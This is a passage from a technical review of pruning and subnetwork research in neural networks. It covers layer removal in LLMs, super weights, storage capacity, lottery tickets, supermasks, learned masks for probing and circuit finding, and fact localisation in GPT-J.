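which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. They averaged d over sample texts, removed the block with the lowest value, and repaired the model with a small amount of further training on web text. The blocks they found were mostly deep in the network, though never at the very end.

MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until pruning had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Beyond that point they dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. In the repaired models, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, even where MMLU scores collapsed. The loss therefore didn't predict the collapse, but at lower levels of pruning it did reflect damage that the MMLU scores didn't.

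Other abilities suffered as soon as any layers were removed. Llama-2-70B's scores fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store knowledge and the deeper ones do more complex computation, such as reasoning. Small errors may instead accumulate over a long answer. The researchers tested this by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and the scores again stayed flat. But the intact model scored about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without it, so writing out the reasoning was not helping even before any layers were removed. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* later found that long reasoning breaks down well before perplexity gets much worse, which leaves both explanations open.

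*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a reason why deep layers can often be removed. Skipping a layer in the second half of a model has little effect on what later layers compute, although nearly all layers affect next-token prediction. Deeper models also seem to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding new steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same under-use of depth in Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes, though some of its measures are unstable. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes one proposed cause. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, and with this design its variance can grow so fast with depth that deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

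### A single indispensable weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ruined LLaMA-7B's performance by setting a single weight, which they call the super weight, to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and deleted 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight.

| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | WikiText-2 perplexity |
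|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight deleted, super activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in the matrix W₂ of an early MLP layer. Entry j of the layer's output is the sum of Wⱼₖxₖ over all neurons k. The super weight multiplies one neuron's very large activation, and this product dominates the sum. The layer adds this large sum, called the super activation, to entry j of the residual stream. It stays there through the later layers, and its size and position are the same for every prompt.

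Without the super weight, the super activation shrinks by 75% and the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" increases about twofold and that of the comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the pruned model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Manually restoring the super activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

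One large entry in a vector can affect all the others because the model rescales the vector before each layer. A common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (1, −1, 1, 100), the root mean square is about 50, so the small entries shrink to about 0.02 in size. If the 100 becomes 0, the root mean square is 0.87 and the same entries become about 1.15, nearly 60 times larger. Later layers would then receive inputs on a different scale from those in training. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that rescaling the other entries is the general function of such outliers.

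Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the one to six super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in each of five models. Perplexity rose more than 300-fold in every case. Deleting the two largest weights in five other models had no effect, which shows that size alone does not identify a super weight. Those models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not search them for activation spikes. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern, in which a very small number of experts are pivotal.

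In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Because these positions stay the same across passages, a super weight does not explain any particular behaviour, such as why the model predicts "cold" after one prompt and "Paris" after another. Deleting it ruins the prediction of "cold", but it ruins most other predictions too. A full description of the network would have to include the super weight and its general function, but the difference between those two answers has to come from parts whose effect varies with the prompt.

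The model also depends on the super weight only while its other weights stay unchanged. In the forum post *Superweight Surgery*, a small trained change to one row of OLMo-1B's weights recovered about 93% of the performance lost by deleting a super weight, without relearning the deleted value. Super weights are a poor place to add new abilities, too. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the super weights, in sets of 100 to 8,192, accuracy on a science quiz fell from 60.7% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

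### Storage capacity

The number of weights a model can lose without losing facts also depends on how much it stores. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight was stored in only 8 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random data, which a model can only memorise, and estimated 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats these results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78 bits per weight, so the limit depends on the model and how it was trained.

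Suppose a model has N weights, can store c bits per weight and currently stores K bits. If pruning does not raise the capacity of each remaining weight, a model with sparsity s can hold at most c(1 − s)N bits. It must then lose at least

K − c(1 − s)N

bits whenever this number is positive. At 2 bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, and 7 billion after losing half its weights.

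| Stored before pruning | Minimum loss at 30% sparsity | Minimum loss at 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion bits (full) | 4.2 billion (30%) | 7 billion (50%) |
| 10.5 billion bits (75% full) | 0.7 billion (7%) | 3.5 billion (33%) |
| 7 billion bits (50% full) | None | None |

Under this assumption, removing half the weights of a full model removes at least half its content, even if its perplexity barely changes. The actual loss will usually be larger, because pruning methods do not rearrange the remaining content to fit in the remaining weights.

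The assumption could fail because the measured limits describe what ordinary training achieves, and a different way of compressing a model might exceed them. A 16-bit weight could physically hold much more than 2 bits of knowledge, and the choice of which weights to delete can itself carry information, up to one bit per original weight at 50% sparsity.

The capacity experiments also do not show how much of its capacity an ordinary language model uses. If the models that Jin and colleagues pruned had been full, removing 30% of the weights should have destroyed at least 30% of their content, yet closed-book TriviaQA accuracy fell by no more than 5%. Either the models had spare capacity, or most of what they lost was content that trivia questions seldom test. The steeper losses on RoleEval make the second explanation plausible without ruling out the first.

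## Winning tickets and subnetworks of random networks

A trained network can still work after losing 90% of its weights, which raises the question of whether it needed them during training. Researchers long had evidence that it did, because networks that were sparse from the start usually ended up less accurate than networks pruned after training. But Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found sparse networks that train well from the start, provided that their weights begin at particular values.

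### The hypothesis and its first test

Let w₀ be the random initial weights of a dense network, meaning one with no weights removed. Ordinary training brings it to its lowest loss on held-out data after j steps, with test accuracy a. The lottery ticket hypothesis states that there is a mask m, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that training from m ⊙ w₀ (with the deleted weights fixed at zero) reaches its lowest loss after j′ steps with accuracy a′, where

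j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because chance gave it initial values that train well. They find it by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network from w₀.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are now closest to zero.
3. Reset the other weights to their values in w₀.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the smaller network.

After n rounds, about 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

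The first test used LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the network's weights reached its lowest loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was highest for tickets with 13.5% of the weights, at about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random values for the remaining weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the original ticket reached its lowest loss 2.5 times as fast as these networks and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask therefore worked only with the initial values it came from. The ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the initial values were not simply close to the final ones.

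The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns only what a subnetwork can do when trained alone. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork. Winning tickets would explain how the dense network learns only if this conjecture were true.

### Rewinding to an early training step

The method failed on larger image classifiers at their usual learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table shows test accuracies from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). ResNet-20 and VGG-16 sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and ResNet-50 sorts photographs from the much larger ImageNet.

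| Network | Full | Ticket reset to w₀ | Same mask, fresh weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

Except in LeNet, the original initial values gave almost no advantage over fresh ones. Rewinding, which resets the weights to their values at a slightly later training step, solved this problem. ResNet-20's subnetworks matched the full network when rewound to about step 500 of 63,000, and VGG-16's did so when rewound to about step 1,000. ResNet-50's had to be rewound to their values after about five of the 90 passes through the data.

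To find out what changes in those early steps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from step k, with the training examples in different random orders. If the final weights are W₁ and W₂, they then measured the error of every mixture

αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1

The network counts as stable if every mixture's error is at most two percentage points above the average error of the two copies. Most of the networks were unstable at step 0, and some mixtures did no better than guessing. At the high sparsities in the table, subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable. Early training had therefore roughly determined where the subnetwork would end up by the rewinding step, so its success no longer depended only on lucky random values.

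The mask also contains information from later training, because it comes from fully trained weights. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) found in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that large networks can be reset all the way to w₀ if the training method is stable. But their tickets seemed to return to the same region of weight space as the dense solution. They concluded that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found existing tickets without training the dense network first.

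An earlier paper, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), bears on the untested conjecture. It compared the final weights of a LeNet ticket trained alone with the final values of the same weights in the full network. The distance was 48, compared with 76 for random subnetworks of the same size, so the ticket learned something closer to its part in the full network than a random subnetwork did. But two runs of the ticket alone, with the data in different orders, ended only 21 apart, so the rest of the network also affected where the ticket's weights ended up.

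A subnetwork can match the full network without being special. In VGG-16, random masks matched it as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only masks from iterative magnitude pruning did, and below 1.2% neither kind did. For ResNet-20, the corresponding limits were 80% and 13.4%.

### Masks that make untrained networks work

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested which parts of the procedure matter. Resetting each kept weight to a constant with the weight's initial sign worked as well as restoring its exact initial value, but using new values with random signs did not. Setting the deleted weights to zero also worked better than setting them to their initial values.

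They explain the second result by the direction in which weights move during training. Suppose training moves one weight from 0.3 to 0.01 and another from 0.3 to 0.9. Magnitude pruning sets the first to 0, very near its trained value, and resets the second to its initial 0.3. Applying the mask therefore does part of the training.

If that is right, a mask should improve an untrained network. Without a mask, such a network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, the same as guessing. When Zhou and colleagues applied a mask from the trained network to the initial weights, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. They use the term "supermask" for a mask that makes an untrained network beat guessing. A mask that kept only the weights that were large after training and still had their initial sign reached about 80%, and 86% when each initial weight was replaced by a constant with the same sign.

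They then trained the mask itself. Every weight stayed at its initial value but had an adjustable probability of being kept. At each step the program drew a mask from these probabilities, measured the loss and adjusted the probabilities to reduce it. The table gives the best accuracies over a range of sparsities, with signed constants as weights. For the learned masks, the program also scaled up the kept weights to make up for the deleted ones. The two CIFAR-10 networks have four and six convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

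| Network | Mask from trained weights | Learned mask | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draws with a method called edge-popup. Each weight has a score, and the network uses only the weights with the top k% of scores in each layer. For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the score s changes at every step by

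s ← s − η · (∂L/∂Iᵥ) · zᵤw

where η is the learning rate, L the loss, Iᵥ the total input to v and zᵤ the output of u. The product zᵤw is what the connection adds to v's input, or would add if it were switched on. If a larger input to v would lower the loss and zᵤw is positive, the score rises. The rule applies to deleted weights too, so a weight can return to the subnetwork when its score becomes high enough.

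On ImageNet, edge-popup found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that reached 73.3% accuracy with 20.6 million of the network's 69 million weights. A trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, reached the same accuracy. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave a higher accuracy of 78.1%. When the random weights were normally distributed instead of signed constants, the subnetwork reached only 68.0%.

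This effect does not require deleting weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) gave each connection a few fixed random values and trained only the choice among them. A fully connected network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### Why large random networks contain good subnetworks

Mathematicians have proved a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the subnetwork needs no training. Given a target network and an allowed error, a sufficiently wide random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The main idea is that a few random numbers have many possible sums. For example, the five numbers 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.09 have 32 subsets, and one of them gives 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.51, which is close to a target of 0.5. A sixth number would double the number of possible sums.

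With n random numbers there are 2ⁿ sums, so the gaps between them shrink exponentially as n grows. Lueker proved in 1998 that, with high probability, every target z between −1 and 1 has a subset S of the numbers X₁, …, Xₙ for which

|z − Σ Xᵢ| ≤ ε, summing over i in S

as long as n is at least a constant times log(1/ε). Halving the allowed error ε therefore requires only a fixed number of extra random numbers. *A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) restates this lemma and notes that the numbers need not be uniformly distributed. It is enough that their distribution contains a uniform one.

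To apply this to a network, the construction replaces one weight z of the target with many paths, each passing through its own ReLU neuron. A path with first weight u and second weight v multiplies its input by uv if the input has the same sign as u, and otherwise outputs zero. Among the paths with positive u, the mask keeps a subset whose products uv add up to about z, and it does the same among the paths with negative u. Repeating this for every weight approximates the whole target network.

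*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) proves that the random network needs to be only a logarithmic factor wider than the target. About d log(dl/ε) random weights suffice for a single linear function of d weights in a network with l layers. The proof does not give a fast way to find the right subset. The search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every network. Edge-popup searches by gradient descent and is not guaranteed to find the best subnetwork.

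### How much information a mask can hold

Training a mask can replace so much ordinary training because a mask can record a lot of information. If it keeps k of n weights, there are C(n, k) possible masks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Specifying one of them takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. If p = k/n is the fraction kept, this is close to

n · [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

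For a network with a million weights, the formula gives:

| Weights kept | Bits to specify the mask | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 881,000 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 469,000 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 81,000 | 8.1 |

For comparison, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and listing the correct class of every image takes about 166,000 bits. A mask that keeps 10% of a million weights could in principle store that list nearly three times over. The mask on Wide ResNet-50 takes about 61 million bits. Edge-popup did best on CIFAR-10 when it kept 30–70% of the weights, which Ramanujan and colleagues explain by noting that the search has the most possible masks to choose from at 50%.

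Choosing a mask to reduce the loss is therefore a form of training. It makes a yes-or-no choice for each weight instead of adjusting a continuous value, but it uses the same data to reduce the same loss. Finding a successful subnetwork this way does not show that the network was using it beforehand. The random MNIST network performed at chance until Zhou and colleagues trained a mask for it. The weights of the subnetwork that scored 98% were already there, but the full network had no ability to read digits that the subnetwork could explain. Masks trained to isolate one task in an already trained network raise the same difficulty, since the search may create an ability as well as find an existing one.

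The number of bits in a mask is only an upper limit on how much information it holds about the task. A mask drawn by coin flips takes just as many bits to write down but holds no information about the task. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular method puts useful information into its masks.

### Controls with shuffled and random masks

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested three ways of choosing a subnetwork to train from its initial weights: the lottery ticket procedure with a single round of pruning, and SNIP and GraSP, which both choose weights before any training, using gradients on a sample of data. In the first check, they pruned using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. In the second, they shuffled each layer's mask, which changed which weights were kept but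 not how many. Neither change reduced the final accuracy.

They then made random masks without looking at any data, using a simple formula to keep a smaller fraction of the weights in deeper layers. The table compares these masks with other methods on ResNet-32. The full network scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

| Starting point for retraining | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
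| Lottery ticket mask, initial weights | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Random mask, initial weights | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Magnitude mask, trained weights | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Magnitude mask, trained weights shuffled | 92.4% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

The lottery ticket masks had no advantage over random ones. When the remaining weights kept their trained values, however, shuffling those values within each layer removed the benefit, because the individual weights held what the network had learned. These results do not overturn the original finding on LeNet, since they concern larger networks in which resetting to the initial values had already failed.

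Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four methods that prune before training in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* and reached the same conclusion. Neither shuffling the masks within layers nor drawing fresh initial weights reduced accuracy. For GraSP, even keeping the weights it ranked worst gave the same accuracy as keeping the ones it ranked best. Both changes did reduce accuracy for magnitude pruning after training.

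In their VGG-16 experiments, random pruning at about the same rate in every layer preserved full accuracy up to 20% sparsity. SNIP preserved it up to 59%. Because SNIP's masks can be shuffled without harm, this improvement comes from dividing the weights well among the layers. Magnitude pruning after training preserved full accuracy up to 93.1% sparsity. When the researchers applied SNIP and magnitude pruning later in training, accuracy rose and the choice of individual weights began to matter.

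More recent work has found masks that pass these tests early on. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) learns a probability of keeping each weight. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, its subnetworks consistently beat versions with shuffled masks, newly initialized weights, or the least probable weights in place of the most probable ones, with the widest gap at high sparsity. It divided weights among layers much as other methods did, which suggests that its advantage came from the choice of individual weights. The 2020 methods therefore did not fail because of a general limit on pruning early. But this method, too, trains its mask, so its success is not evidence that the dense network would have relied on the same weights.

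### Many winning subnetworks in BERT

The experiment can also start from the weights of a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) looked for subnetworks of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that could then learn a specific task as well as the full model. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, a subnetwork with 10% of the weights scored 90.0, against 90.2 for the full model. On a reading test, the highest successful sparsity (the share of weights removed) was only 40%. A mask based on BERT's original training task, filling in missing words, also gave winning tickets for five of the ten tasks at the highest sparsity each allowed.

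If a subnetwork wins because it contains the linguistic knowledge a task needs, we should be able to identify that knowledge from its parts. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested this on nine language tasks. They removed whole attention heads and MLP layers from BERT for as long as it kept at least 90% of its score. They compared the resulting "good" subnetworks with random ones of the same size, and with "bad" ones filled first with the removed parts. They then reset each subnetwork to BERT's original weights and retrained it on the task.

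After retraining, random subnetworks mostly did as well as good ones. Bad ones averaged 0.67, compared with 0.42 for always giving the most common answer, and did about as well as older language systems. A subnetwork of the same size with random weights averaged 0.52, so even the parts that seemed least useful retained something useful from BERT's original training. But the good subnetworks usually contained more than half the model, so a bad one of equal size had to include some of the same parts. When Prasanna and colleagues deleted individual weights instead of whole parts, good subnetworks did clearly better than random ones, and random ones did better than bad ones.

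The good subnetworks also changed from run to run. The researchers repeated the pruning with five random starting points for the small classifier on top of BERT, keeping BERT's own starting weights the same. Agreement about which heads survived, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.15 and 0.32 for every task. Most heads had low importance scores, so the method could have removed many different sets of them with about equal success. The surviving heads also did not consistently show attention patterns with a recognisable linguistic meaning. A single run was therefore poor evidence that the task needed the surviving heads or that the removed heads had no function.

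## Subnetworks that perform a single task

Prasanna and colleagues retrained BERT's subnetworks before testing them, so they measured what those subnetworks could learn. To find out which weights a trained network already uses for one behaviour, researchers freeze all its weights and train only a mask that removes some of them. If the masked network still shows the behaviour, the remaining weights are enough to produce it. But training the mask may have created the ability rather than found it, as can happen when a mask is trained on a random network.

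### Training a mask on a frozen network

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it cannot directly train a mask of zeros and ones. Researchers therefore give each weight a random gate between 0 and 1 and train a number θᵢ that controls how likely the gate is to open. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use the "hard-concrete" gate. For each weight, the program draws a number Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

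Sᵢ = σ((ln(Uᵢ/(1 − Uᵢ)) + θᵢ)/β)

Zᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2Sᵢ − 0.1))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The second line stretches that range slightly and cuts off the ends, so the gate Zᵢ is sometimes exactly 0 or exactly 1. If w is the list of d frozen weights and L the loss on the task, training minimises

average of L(Z ⊙ w) + (λ/d) Σ σ(θᵢ + β ln 11)

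The average is over examples and random draws. Each term in the sum is the probability that a gate is above zero, so the second part penalises masks that keep many weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In each training step, the program draws all the gates, runs the masked network on some examples and adjusts every θᵢ slightly to lower the total. Suppose the network is a single weight of 2 that should turn the input 1 into 2, the loss is half the squared error, and β and λ are both 1. If θ is 0 and the draw is U = 0.6, then S = 0.6, Z = 0.62 and the output is 1.24. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is (1.24 − 2) × 2 × 1.2 × 0.24 = −0.44, and the slope of the penalty is 0.08. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.36, so the gate is more likely to open next time. If the input and the correct output had both been 0, the weight would not have affected the loss, and the penalty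 alone would have lowered θ to −0.08.

A gate of 0.62 changes the weight's size, which could change what the network computes. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore round a similar gate, the Gumbel-sigmoid, to 0 or 1 whenever they run the network, and ignore the rounding only when they compute gradients. They choose the penalty by training a mask on everything the network can do and raising the penalty until performance starts to drop. A penalty that is too weak leaves unneeded weights in the masks, so different functions seem to share more weights than they do, while one that is too strong removes weights the task needs.

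### Comparison with untrained networks

Cao and colleagues used masks to find out what BERT had learned about grammar and names. They trained a mask over BERT's neurons together with a small classifier on its output, then repeated this on two versions of BERT with random weights. One kept the original word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, and the other had random embeddings too.

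| Task | BERT | Random weights, original embeddings | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing (which word depends on which) | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Part-of-speech tagging scored 93.4 with BERT's trained layers and 87.5 with random layers, so most of the score comes from the embeddings, the mask and the classifier. The gap of 33 points for parsing is much better evidence that training put something useful into the layers. The subnetworks were spread evenly in the network with random layers, but in BERT the weights for tagging were mostly in earlier layers than those for parsing, which were in earlier layers than those for names.

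### Removing the subnetwork

A mask shows that some weights are sufficient for a task. To test whether the network depends on them, researchers invert the mask, which deletes those weights and keeps the rest. Csordás and colleagues found and inverted such masks for a network that adds or multiplies two-digit numbers and gives the last two digits of the result.

| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
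|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% |
| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

Each mask isolates one operation. With the addition mask, the network tends to add even when the input tells it to multiply. The separation is incomplete, however, because inverting the multiplication mask, which deletes the multiplication weights, also ruins addition. Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two share many weights in the first and last layers. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), a paper on a software library for training such masks, found a similar overlap in a two-layer transformer, where the subnetworks for addition and multiplication were almost identical in the first MLP layer.

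A second network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. It learned addition twice instead of using the same hidden weights for both. Deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. Csordás and colleagues checked that their method could detect sharing by copying the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers' input distinguished the two sums. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. The researchers suggest that networks seldom reuse a function because it is hard to learn to send different data through the same weights without changing the data on the way.

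The network still got about 90% of both sums right when the inverted masks deleted only the selected hidden weights and left the first and last layers whole. It seems to contain several hidden subnetworks that can each perform the task, so a mask may find one and miss the others.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks use separate subnetworks for the parts of a single task. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. They trained one mask to find a subnetwork for "inside" and another to find one for "touching". If the network computes the two separately, the "inside" subnetwork should be more accurate on examples that depend on "inside" than on the others, and deleting it should lower the network's accuracy more on those examples. Most of the results for image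 networks and for BERT-Small, a small language model, fitted this pattern.

In untrained networks, masks could also isolate one rule, but deleting the subnetwork did not have the expected selective effect. In the image network ResNet-50, deletion reduced accuracy to chance on every task. Deleting the subnetwork, by inverting the mask, was therefore a better test than isolating it. Even so, three of the six results for the trained ResNet-50 did not differ significantly from those for untrained networks. Lepori and colleagues also chose the mask-training settings that gave the clearest separation in the trained networks and reused them for the untrained ones, which favours the trained networks.

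### Grafting fine-tuned weights

A mask need not set the other weights to zero. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, in which a language model that has already learned from general text trains further on one task. If w₀ holds the weights before fine-tuning and w₁ the weights after it, their "grafted" model has the weights

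w₀ + m ⊙ (w₁ − w₀)

The mask m selects which changes to keep. In RoBERTa, keeping the changes to fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on all the tasks tested. Accuracy was 92.4% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 92.3% after full fine-tuning, and 84.7% at judging whether a passage answers a question, compared with 88.0%. Among very small sets of weights, those selected by the learned mask did far better than those chosen at random or those that had changed most.

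These few weights need the rest of the model to perform the task. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even subnetworks with 90% of the weights failed without retraining. The graft therefore identifies the change that makes the model perform the task, but the other weights still carry out most of the computation. The grafted models also gave different answers from the fully fine-tuned ones about 5% of the time on single-sentence tasks and 11% on sentence-pair tasks, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better.

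Whether such a small set exists depends on how the model was trained. Plain gradient descent produced one. Single-task training with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, did so only with an added penalty on the total change in the weights. In a model fine-tuned on eight datasets at once, the sets for different tasks overlapped little, and each helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. This held even with AdamW.

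### Masks over connections

Many researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that produce one behaviour. Because a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers all share the residual stream, each of these components has a connection, or edge, to every later one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a gate for each edge. Removing an edge does not set its contribution to zero. If yⱼ is the output of component j on the real prompt and ỹⱼ its output on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, component i receives

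Σ [zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ]

where the sum runs over the earlier components. Training minimises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down.

One test of edge pruning uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". In GPT-2 Small, edge pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that matched the full model as closely as a circuit with 3.2% found by ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges one at a time. Researchers rarely know the correct circuit in a real model, but they had compiled two small transformers from known programs, and edge pruning recovered the exact circuits in both.

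In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 1,041 of 3.9 million edges evaluated true-or-false expressions with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the full model. During the test, the other 99.97% of edges still carried the full model's activations for an altered version of each prompt, including everything the two versions had in common, so the result does not show that these edges can be deleted. The circuit contains only the edges needed to distinguish the two versions, and its answer still differed from the full model's in 10% of cases.

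### New inputs and repeated runs

A mask can overfit the examples used to find it, just as weights can. Earlier circuit studies often tested a circuit on the same examples they had used to find it, so Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test sets. A harder test uses inputs of a different kind. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then trained masks on only some kinds of command. The masked networks often failed on the other kinds, although these followed the same rules and the full networks handled them. The networks had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations of words, and the masks removed the weights needed for the other commands.

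*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) shows that a set of components can be stable and still depend on wording. Nearly all the same core attention heads turned up in separate searches on different kinds of relation between words. With new sentence templates, the measured effect fell by 11–14% for three families of relations and by 44% for the fourth, taxonomy.

Repeating the search on the same network shows how much the result depends on chance. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of image classes, 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both. Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning from 12 random starting points and found circuits that were about equally faithful to the model, but by the same measure they overlapped by only 50–70%. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share 67–82% of their edges, so finding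 an edge in one circuit is weak evidence that the model needs it.

Retraining the network can change the result even more. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differ only in their random seed. Each version completes sentences like the one about Juana with 91–99% accuracy. The smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer on at least 90% of prompts has one head in two versions, two heads in four versions and three heads in three versions. In the remaining version, the smallest set found has five heads. A circuit that is accurate for one version may therefore be wrong for another.

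Tests with random masks also need repeating. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applied random masks to different parts of a Gemma model with one billion weights. In one check, the effects of masking two different parts differed by 0.173 on average, while the effects of different random masks on the same part differed by 0.135. A researcher who uses a single random mask for comparison could easily mistake this variation between masks for a real difference.

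### Localisation and editing

If researchers have found where a network stores something, that should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures

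(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

where each p is the probability of the correct answer. A value of 1 means that restoring those layers fully recovers the answer.

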